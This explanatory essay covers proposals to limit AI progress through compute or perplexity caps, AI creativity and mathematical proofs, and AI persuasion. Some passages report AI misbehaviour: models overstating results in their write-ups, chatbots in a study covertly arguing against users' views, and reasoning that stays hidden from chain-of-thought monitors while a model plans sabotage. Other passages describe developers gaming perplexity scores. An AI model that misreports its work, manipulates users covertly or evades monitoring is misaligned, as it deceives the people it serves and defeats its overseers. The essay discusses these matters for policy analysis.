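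Distillation is another way to stay under a compute limit. A company might use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model, then 10²⁴ to train a small one to imitate it. The Commission's guidelines don't count the large model's training toward the small one's total, so the small model would fall well below the European threshold despite having many of the large model's abilities. The large model would still be covered if its developer was subject to the law. A worldwide ban on large training runs would stop developers from making new large models to imitate, but they could still distill existing ones.

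A limit on training compute doesn't cover test-time compute, so a developer who may not train a larger model can still run its existing model for longer on each problem, though this gets expensive. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* likens extra training to better intuition and extra test-time compute to more methodical thinking. Forethought warns that many people misread the charts of these gains, which show compute on a logarithmic scale. If each equal improvement takes ten times as much compute as the one before, three improvements make every answer a thousand times as expensive. A government might pay that to design one weapon, but a company could hardly offer it to millions of customers.

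The main reply to these objections is that compute is still the easiest quantity to measure in advance. An inspector can check it from outside by counting the chips in a data centre and reading its electricity meter, without understanding anything about the model. Compute works reasonably well as a first filter, provided that tests of the finished model can correct it, as they can under the European rules. The objections are much more serious for a treaty that relies on compute to prevent superintelligence from being built, because one missed training run could produce it.

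### OpenAI's proposal

A limit on loss would at least account for better algorithms. If a new method let a developer reach the same loss with a third of the compute, a compute limit would not reflect the improvement, but a loss limit would still apply. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity as a measure that all developers could share. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI techniques draw on an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a huge body of text.

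Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. If a model assigns probabilities of one half, one quarter and one eighth to the three correct tokens in a text, its average loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the average loss.

OpenAI published log-perplexities for its own models for the first time. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that they run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest models. These correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.2. Over that range, OpenAI's models went from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and results on open mathematical problems.

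Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2 (from the essay, as quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). None of the other proposals comes as close to predicting a threshold, but Pachocki adds that he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be. He extrapolates from earlier improvements, and nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, as Yudkowsky pointed out when OpenAI published the graph.

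Pachocki wants developers to promise not to pass a first limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One example he gives of such a milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone. He doesn't say where the first limit should be.

Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman don't name a first limit either, or say who would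 check that companies kept to it.

They call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Unlike an IQ score, which compares a person with other people, perplexity measures how well a model predicts a piece of text. People can be scored on the same scale, but this doesn't help much. Legg and Hutter put human prediction of English at about 1 bit per character. Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 is about 2.8 bits per token, or roughly 0.7 bits per character at about four characters per token. The texts were different, so the comparison is rough, but this 2022 model was probably already better than people at predicting text. It was nowhere near superintelligent. A limit on capability "relative to people" would therefore need some other measure to relate perplexity scores to what people can do.

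### Why two scores may not be comparable

Models divide text into tokens in different ways, which affects their perplexity. Suppose two models both give the word "lighthouse" a probability of one sixteenth. The first treats it as a single token, so its loss is 2.77 and its perplexity is 16. The second splits it into "light" and "house" and gives each part a probability of one quarter. Its loss per token is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, although it predicted the word no better.

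Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would seem much closer to any limit if loss per token were simply compared. Several people at OpenAI replied that it would be easy to adjust for this. They are right, because a tester can add up the loss over a whole document and divide by the number of characters instead of tokens.

The same problem can affect one company's own figures. OpenAI's vocabulary about doubled in size between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for the change. A larger vocabulary usually packs more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict, so an uncorrected graph would make the later models look worse than they are.

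Adjusting for the choice of test text is harder. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) separate the text used to measure perplexity into 546 domains, because a single figure hides the differences between kinds of language. For example, model A might have a loss of 0.6 on computer code and 2.0 on legal documents, while model B has 0.7 and 1.6. A looks better on a test that is nine tenths code and one tenth legal documents, averaging 0.74 to B's 0.79, but B looks better if the test is split evenly, averaging 1.15 to A's 1.30.

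OpenAI measured its models on code, which is much easier to predict than ordinary prose. That probably explains most of the gap between GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 and Chinchilla's 1.97. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models also train on more code than older ones did, so the graph may exaggerate their general progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested a range of models on code, web pages and other text, all newer than the models' training data. Scores on the three mixtures correlated strongly, which suggests the choice of test text matters less than Ord feared, at least for models anyone can download.

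In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an independent organisation could fairly easily create one test set for all the leading companies. It would have to keep the text secret, because a model trained on that text would score far better on it than on similar text it hadn't seen.

Even on the same text and with the same tokens, a model with lower perplexity may make fewer correct predictions. Suppose one model always gives the right token a probability of 51 per cent. It picks the right token every time, and its loss is 0.67. Another gives the right token 99 per cent nine times out of ten, but the tenth time it gives the right token 10 per cent and confidently picks a wrong one. Its loss is 0.24. Perplexity depends on how confident a model is in the right token as well as how often it picks it, so a limit on perplexity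 would stop the second model first.

Nobody knows how low the score can go, either, which Pachocki himself lists as a difficulty. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the avoidable loss if the lowest possible score on OpenAI's test text is 0.6, but only a fifth if it is 0.3.

### Progress after pretraining

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also have similar pretraining scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved in between, including its first reasoning models. Pretraining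 began to improve quickly again only with GPT-5.3.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. The estimate uses 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and Epoch AI's capability index, the rescaled version of the scale that combines many tests. The index rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. About 52 per cent of the progress would therefore have continued under the limit, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent.

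On those figures, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It might do less, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money into other sources of progress. Ivanov also isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models. Halving the speed would still gain a lot of time for safety research, but it wouldn't keep AI below a fixed level, since progress at half speed would eventually pass any level.

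Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, who helped discover the 2020 scaling laws, answered Pachocki within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but warned that it leaves out reinforcement learning. As Lorica summarises the reply, a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, although that stage has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

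Larsen and colleagues think reinforcement learning alone may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could probably help build smarter ones despite a perplexity limit. If so, the limit might not prevent superintelligence even if every company obeyed it.

### Gaming the score, and saving up progress

Companies usually want their models to score well on tests, but a limit on perplexity would give them a reason to make their scores worse, which is easy to do. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite.

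Another version would be harder to catch. Suppose one token in 1,000 contains a Z, and the developer makes the model give those tokens such low probabilities that each has a loss of 100. This adds 0.1 to the average loss. A model with a true score of 0.70 would then score 0.80, which would cancel out half of the improvement in OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5.

Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code, or by training the model a little further to see whether the missing ability comes back. They would have more trouble with changes made for legitimate reasons. A developer might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps in the middle of text, and either could change its score on ordinary prediction. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman calls perplexity easy to game and prefers limits on compute. Davidmanheim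 replies that most other measures of capability would be easier to game. This is probably true of exams, since a model can lower its score just by giving some wrong answers.

A limit could also lead to a sudden jump in progress when it ended. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, companies would have methods nine times as efficient after a two-year limit and could use them all at once. Somebody might also steal the unused methods and ignore the limit. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict work on better pretraining algorithms too. They favour the proposal even without that restriction, because a delay is useful unless the later rush does more harm than the extra time did good, and because companies could improve a flawed standard once they had one. However, they think other ways of slowing AI are better.

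A limit on compute lets better algorithms accumulate in the same way, and it doesn't measure the ones that companies put to use. An employee of METR, writing in a personal capacity as Tenobrus, makes this point in a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, so perplexity is a better guide than compute alone. But outsiders can count compute, whereas to learn a model's perplexity they must either test the model with the company's permission or trust the company's figure. It would make sense to use compute to decide which models need checking and perplexity to help show how far they have advanced.

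### Reasoning that nobody can read

Perplexity may be more useful as a warning about oversight than as a measure of general intelligence. Developers currently monitor models partly by reading the reasoning that models write out before answering. This works only while a model needs to write its reasoning down. If a model can plan a data theft without writing anything, developers can monitor only its actions.

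*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that the ability to reason without visible steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without written reasoning, and asks every leading company to publish the relationship for its own models. The post adds that design changes can strengthen the effect. For example, GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a "looped" transformer, which runs data through the same layers several times and so can do more work before writing each token.

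These findings support a limit on pretraining better than the comparison with IQ does. They also weaken one objection to such a limit. If companies had to stop improving pretraining and relied instead on reinforcement learning and long written reasoning, more of a model's thinking might stay readable. Reinforcement learning could still teach a model to write misleading reasoning, so monitors would have to check that the reasoning matched what the model did.

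According to Constantin, OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Testers could investigate this directly by giving models with different perplexities the same tasks, forbidding written reasoning, and recording the longest task each one can complete. Suppose a model at 0.80 could do work that takes a person five minutes without writing out its reasoning, and one at 0.70 could do an hour's work. If an hour were enough to plan serious sabotage, the companies would have a reason to stop somewhere above 0.70. The number would then mark the point where one method of oversight fails, which could happen well before a system is superintelligent.

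## Whether creativity belongs in the comparison

Neither compute nor perplexity shows directly whether a model can have a good new idea. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence includes scientific creativity, but people disagree about whether a definition should. Some think creativity has to be listed, because otherwise a system might qualify by doing routine work extremely well. Others think listing it is redundant, since nobody could outdo the world's best scientists without being creative. The physicist David Deutsch thinks creativity is a distinct ability that scale alone won't supply. Some people doubt that artistic creativity can be compared at all, because there is no neutral way to decide which of two poems is better.

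### Boden's three kinds of creativity

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. A random string of letters is new but worthless, and next year's train timetable is new and useful but surprises nobody. Boden also separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A child who notices that adding up the odd numbers from 1 gives squares (1 + 3 + 5 = 9) is creative in the personal sense, but a comparison with the best human experts is mostly about the historical sense.

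Boden describes three ways of being creative. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas that people don't usually put together, as when physicists pictured the atom as a tiny solar system. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing style or set of rules, such as a new chess opening. Transformative creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas they couldn't have had before. For two thousand years, for example, geometers assumed that a line has exactly one parallel through any point not on it. In the nineteenth century, a few dropped the assumption and discovered geometries in which the angles of a triangle don't add up to 180 degrees.

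Exploration and transformation are hard to separate because it isn't always clear what the rules are. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins (2006) argued in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* that transformation is a kind of exploration, a search through possible sets of rules. If so, they may differ only in difficulty.

### Move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to some commentators, because strong players rarely put a stone so far from the edge in that kind of position. AlphaGo had learned from human games to estimate how likely a person was to play each move, and it gave this one a chance of about one in 10,000. It chose the move anyway because its search and its training against itself led it to favour the resulting position.

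Move 37 was new, surprising and valuable. On Boden's scheme it is better described as exploratory than transformative, because AlphaGo worked within the rules and aim of Go. Human players' habits did change. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, and found that players made better and more unusual decisions after superhuman programs appeared. But if "the rules" included players' habits, any discovery that people copied would count as transformative. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has said that inventing a game as good as Go would be a higher level of creativity than finding a new move in it.

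### Does a definition need to mention it?

Creativity can arguably be left out of the comparison because scientists already value results that are new, surprising and useful. A system that produced better science than any human would therefore already be creative in Boden's sense.

The argument works only if the definition scores science the right way. Suppose a system takes on 100 research problems. It beats the best human team on 99 of them by applying known methods faster and more carefully, but fails on the last, which requires a new concept. The system has succeeded at "practically every" problem, but the one it missed could be as important as quantum mechanics and matter more than all the others.

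The standard that Genewein and colleagues set is harder to pass without creativity, because the system has to beat whole research fields working for ten years. Fields do sometimes produce a new theory in a decade, as physicists did in the 1920s. Mentioning creativity therefore adds little to a definition like that, but it adds more to one that relies on set tasks, where the people who wrote the tasks have already done some of the creative work.

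If a system far outperformed every laboratory on problems people gave it but never came up with an important theory of its own, that would show that creativity has to be listed in the comparison. If the ability to come up with new theories developed along with the other abilities, listing creativity would be unnecessary.

### Tests of ideas

Psychologists often test divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas. In the Divergent Association Task, a person names ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A computer scores the list by how rarely the words appear in similar contexts, so "cat, treaty, magnesium" scores higher than "cat, dog, horse".

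*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with 100,000 people on this test. GPT-4 beat the average person, but the more creative half of the people averaged higher than any of the models, and the top tenth scored higher still. The models are old, so current ones may do better. GPT-4 also kept using the same few words, such as "microscope", which suggests that running many copies of a model adds less variety than asking many people.

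Even a very high score would be weak evidence of superintelligence, because the test measures only how different the answers are, without regard to their value. A program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary would probably do quite well.

Research ideas are a better test. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas written by 49 specialists in language technology with ideas Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated on the same topics. Other specialists rated the ideas without knowing where they came from. On a scale of 1 to 10, the model's ideas averaged 5.6 for novelty and the specialists' ideas 4.8. But the model soon began to repeat itself, and only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated on a topic were distinct.

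In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same researchers recruited 43 specialists to carry out randomly assigned ideas from the two groups. The specialists spent about 100 hours each on the work and wrote short papers, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The model's lead disappeared, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

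A proposal can sound original because nobody has tried anything like it, and the reason may be that it doesn't work. Ratings of untested ideas therefore measure novelty and surprise much better than value. The 2024 model's results are a poor guide to how current models would perform, but the method is worth repeating with them.

Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 per cent. The models' write-ups also overstated the results.

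Epoch AI also tried two newer models that already knew about the human method. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task. So the test measures engineering skill as well as invention, because a model can know the right idea and still be unable to make it work. The low scores are good evidence that those models couldn't replace AI researchers, but they don't show which part of the job the models couldn't do.

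### The mathematical results of 2026

In the same month, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is like that of a caterer who can include or leave out each of *n* dishes. Every guest has three wishes, such as "serve soup" or "no fish", and is happy if at least one is met. The caterer has to find out whether some menu would please everybody. There are 2ⁿ possible menus, or about 10³⁰ for 100 dishes. Faster methods than trying every menu were already known, but the hypothesis held that the exponent in any method's running time must grow at least in proportion to *n*. The new algorithms have an exponent that eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*.

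Genewein and colleagues list refutations from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, though people had posed the problem and developed the field around it. The result was surprising and valuable because many other results had assumed the hypothesis. It is probably exploratory on Boden's scheme, because the algorithm solves an existing problem under the existing rules of computation. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so they evidently didn't need a new way of thinking to follow it.

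AI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow is an even clearer case of exploration. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes a proof by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, made with heavy use of AI, that the flow can break down in finite time even without an outside force. The proof follows one of the routes that mathematicians expected to work. A computer finds an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, and the proof then shows that an exact solution exists close to it.

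Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below a given number can stray from the expected count. The proof surprised nearly everyone. Forecasters on Metaculus had expected a solution around 2035 (Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

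Part of the idea was old, since mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, number systems that behave somewhat like polynomials. One proof, by Stepanov, relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at the same point. For example, (*x* − 2)³ is zero at 2 with multiplicity three, which we can detect by differentiating, because its first two derivatives are also zero there. Anything similar is much harder to find for the whole numbers, which have no obvious derivative.

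Alpöge writes that he was trying to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and guided the work to a comparable situation in the real problem. This led to chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, as a substitute for multiplicity. Claude suggested that the chain needed √*X* links for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand. Alpöge says this was one of many suggestions that amazed him, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He also admits he has little mastery of one of the main fields involved.

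Alpöge's own part was still considerable. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says the result seems to have required his expert guidance, unlike other recent AI results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that he worked with Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. AI seems able to find many new proofs without human guidance, although its most famous one came from working with a person.

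The credit can't be divided neatly. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes a similar dispute over OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes result. Quanta Magazine quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers on an AI refutation of the unit distance conjecture, a problem about points in a plane. He said the model had used difficult mathematics produced by people, but that no human should get credit for the solution itself. That seems fair, since human mathematicians also build on other people's work and we still call them creative.

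### How new were the ideas?

In March 2026 Terence Tao said that solving a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, by the neuroscientist Tony Zador, recounts this forecast and reports that mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof. Tao's two possibilities correspond closely to Boden's transformative and combinational creativity, and on present evidence the proof is combinational.

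Zador mapped the steps of five computer-checked proofs onto 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered 12 fields, the most of the five, and 29 per cent of its links joined steps in different fields. This fits Tao's first impression that the proof uses the full power of modern work in two large areas of mathematics, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. But the map is rough, because Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, had software sort the steps, partly by file name. A formal proof also has to spell out any background results that its library lacks, so some of the breadth may come from old material.

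Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search in chess. The comparison is partly useful, because a model that has read every field can look for connections in more places than a specialist. But trying every possible argument would be as hopeless as trying every line of play in chess. Claude must have been good at judging which arguments were worth trying, and that judgment is a large part of what we admire in a creative mathematician.

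The verdict could change as people come to understand the proof. It would be reasonable to call the idea transformative if the chain of theta lifts proved to be a general substitute for differentiating whole numbers and mathematicians used it to solve unrelated problems. If the argument turned out to be a clever combination of known theorems, it would still be a great achievement, but of Boden's first kind.

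### Does anyone have to understand the idea?

Boden's definition also requires value, and mathematicians disagree about how valuable a proof is if nobody understands it. The original Riemann proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

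De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs should give people insight they can share and build on. Writing about Navier–Stokes shortly before OpenAI announced its result, Tao (2026) worried that an AI solution could settle the problem but spoil it as a source of further advances. People often develop new methods while working on a hard problem, and they may lose interest once they know the answer.

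Still, a correct proof has value before anybody understands it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of those are now theorems. Yates suggests that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's Move 37. Both were surprising, but Go players could copy the move the next day, while mathematicians can't yet reuse much of the proof's argument.

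Work on the proof is making progress. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI systems, which reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that the guide does not yet prove. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic used Claude to cut the Lean code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 less than a week after the announcement.

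When comparing abilities, it makes sense to score proving and explaining separately, because otherwise the assessment of Claude's creativity in November would depend on how quickly people read its work in December. Still, a system that could prove theorems but not explain them would be worse than human mathematicians at an important part of their job, and a definition that covers nearly all cognitive tasks should count that against it.

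### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch thinks machines could be creative. In his 2012 essay *Creative blocks*, he argues that general AI must be possible because a computer can in principle simulate any physical process, including a brain. He thinks the obstacle is that nobody understands how people create new explanations, and that programmers can't specify this ability the way they specify everything else a program does.

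A programmer can easily specify what a payroll program should produce and test whether it does. Nobody can specify the next great theory of physics in the same way, because that would require already having the theory. Deutsch concludes that better performance at existing tasks won't lead to general intelligence. In a text published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he wrote that no one was any better at programming a general AI than Alan Turing would have been.

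He also argues that new theories don't come from extending patterns in data. For years, every calendar he saw showed a year beginning with "19", until one day they began with "20". Anyone who understood calendars expected the change, but no one could have predicted it from the pattern alone. Deutsch (2019) makes a similar point about Bayesian updating, which adjusts the probability of each hypothesis as evidence comes in. Updating can choose among existing guesses or fine-tune them, but it can't produce a new one. A gambler who considers only "fair coin" and "biased coin" will never discover by updating that the dealer is switching coins.

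One reply is that a program could start with every possible guess. The theoretical agent AIXI does this by considering all computable environments, so in principle it only needs to update its beliefs. In practice there are far too many hypotheses to check, so the program has to find the good ones. A commenter on *Creative blocks* says that creativity must therefore be some form of search, which past experience can guide. This is close to Wiggins's view of transformation, and it describes fairly well what AI systems did in mathematics.

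The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a strong counterexample to a simple version of Deutsch's argument. It was enough that people could specify how to recognise a correct proof, even though nobody could have specified the algorithm in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

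Deutsch makes the good point in reply that explanations don't come with a fixed test. A theory of why a civilisation collapsed has to fit the evidence, but historians also argue about what evidence matters and what a good explanation would look like, and they invent new criticisms as they do. In mathematics, by contrast, a computer can check the steps, and people had already chosen the problem. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* summarises a later talk in which Deutsch held that progress in AI is not progress in general AI.

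Taken strictly, that claim would let Deutsch dismiss any success as mere AI. To be a useful prediction, it has to rule something out. A fair test would be whether a scaled-up version of today's systems can choose its own question, propose a new explanation that experts find illuminating, and predict an observation that nobody expected. If it did this several times, Deutsch would be wrong about scale. If systems with thousands of times more compute kept solving the problems people gave them but never did this, his view would be much more convincing.

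### Could a model have discovered gravity?

Alexander Lerchner, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, has a related worry he calls the "abstraction barrier". Human writing contains concepts that people have drawn from the world, such as force, species and inflation. A model trained on that writing can use and combine those concepts but may be unable to form new ones of the same depth.

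A related thought experiment is to train a model only on text from before Isaac Newton. That text would include Kepler on planetary orbits and Galileo on falling bodies. Would the model infer that the same force governs both, or would it only produce very good pre-Newtonian astronomy?

The answer might depend on the exact cutoff date of the training text. Newton published his theory in 1687, but Robert Hooke had already suggested to him that the sun's pull weakens with the square of distance. A model trained on text up to 1686 would therefore start much closer to Newton's theory than one trained on text up to 1600. The later model would still have to turn Hooke's suggestion into a mathematical theory that explained the motion of the planets.

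Hassabis has proposed a similar test. A developer would give a system only the knowledge that Einstein had and see whether it came up with general relativity, which he completed in 1915. The theory explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, so it is a good example of transformative creativity. Einstein drew on earlier work, including the mathematics of curved spaces and measurements of an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 seconds of arc per century. Testers could check the system's theory against that drift. They would also have to decide whether to tell the system to look for a new theory of gravity, because choosing that problem was part of Einstein's achievement.

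Researchers have begun to build models that could be used for experiments like these. Ranke-4B, announced in 2025 by a project from Zurich and Cologne, is a family of models trained on text from before dates such as 1913 and 1929. The researchers built them to study how people in the past thought, rather than to rediscover physics. Each model has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 80 billion tokens, which took about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 400 times as much text, with about 5,000 times as much compute. If a Ranke model failed to discover general relativity, the most likely reason would be that it was too small.

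More compute wouldn't fully solve this, because writing from before 1915 is limited, and there is far less from before 1687. A success could also mislead, because old books often survive in modern editions, and one introduction that mentions Einstein could reveal the answer. Success without such leaks would be strong evidence against the abstraction barrier, while failure would be weak evidence for it.

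There is already some evidence that AI can form concepts that people lack, at least in games. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess without any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from its network that didn't appear in human play and used them to choose practice positions for four grandmasters. All four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. This suggests that learning from experience can take a system beyond human concepts when the rules are clear and practice is fast. Physics is harder, since nobody knows all the rules and experiments can take years.

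Open problems offer a cleaner test than old books. For example, researchers could give a current system everything known about dark matter and ask for a theory that predicts the result of a measurement nobody has made. The answer can't be in the training data, because nobody knows it, but researchers would have to wait for the measurement to check the theory.

### Judging the arts

In mathematics and physics, people who dislike an idea can still find out that it is right. Poetry has no such check, so the result of comparing poems depends on who the judges are and what they know.

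Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, showed readers poems by famous poets and imitations by an early version of ChatGPT. The readers, most of them not experts, correctly identified the author as human or AI only 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They also rated the AI poems higher on average. But people gave a poem lower ratings when the researchers told them that AI had written it.

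Expert judges don't settle the matter either. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared imitations of 50 award-winning authors' styles by trained writers and AI models. Expert readers strongly preferred the human versions when the models worked only from instructions and examples, while ordinary readers were divided. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI versions.

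These are impressive results for AI, but imitating an established author is at most exploratory creativity. They don't show that a model could develop a style that other writers would want to imitate. In November 2026, Mowshowitz, who uses the leading models constantly, still called them "remarkably bad" at writing, the same week he reported the Riemann proof.

Some comparisons of creative work can be meaningful even without a neutral measure. If critics from many countries, reading without knowing who wrote what, preferred a system's novels to the best human ones year after year, it would be stubborn to insist that nobody could compare them. If the ranking kept changing with the judges, people who want to leave the arts out would have a good case.

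A definition that includes the arts therefore needs to specify who judges the work, whether they know who wrote what, and, because tastes change, when they judge it. *Moby-Dick* sold poorly after it came out in 1851, and critics didn't generally recognise it as a masterpiece until the 1920s. If an AI system wrote something equally strange, it might take as long to establish whether the work was better than what people write.

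## Social skill, wisdom, bodies, agency and consciousness

Bostrom's 1998 definition includes general wisdom and social skills alongside scientific creativity. He again counted social intuition and wisdom as parts of intelligence, together with "book-smarts", in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009). His 2014 definition has no such list, and neither do most later definitions. Other writers think a superintelligence would also need a body, agency or consciousness.

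### Social skill

Listing social skill separately matters when somebody turns the definition into a test, even though "virtually all cognitive tasks" already covers teaching, negotiating and managing a team. ASI-Bench, for example, consists of 60 scientific research projects, so a system could get full marks on it without having social skills.

The best evidence on social skill concerns persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people argue for the same positions on British policy in online chats. Members of the public rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was human. The human debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice, did an average of eight hours of paid research, and could win up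 to £1,000. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat.

| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
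| AI | About 13 |

In another experiment, AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21p, and the fundraisers raised it by 7p.

Much of AI's advantage came from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to the debaters' length and pace, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Whether AI's advantage here is superhuman social skill depends partly on whether speed counts, and definitions of superintelligence differ on that.

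The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation about the topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion without that agreement. The study gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots covertly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, although a more sensitive three-question scale showed a slight shift. A single openly persuasive conversation moved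 support by 21 points.

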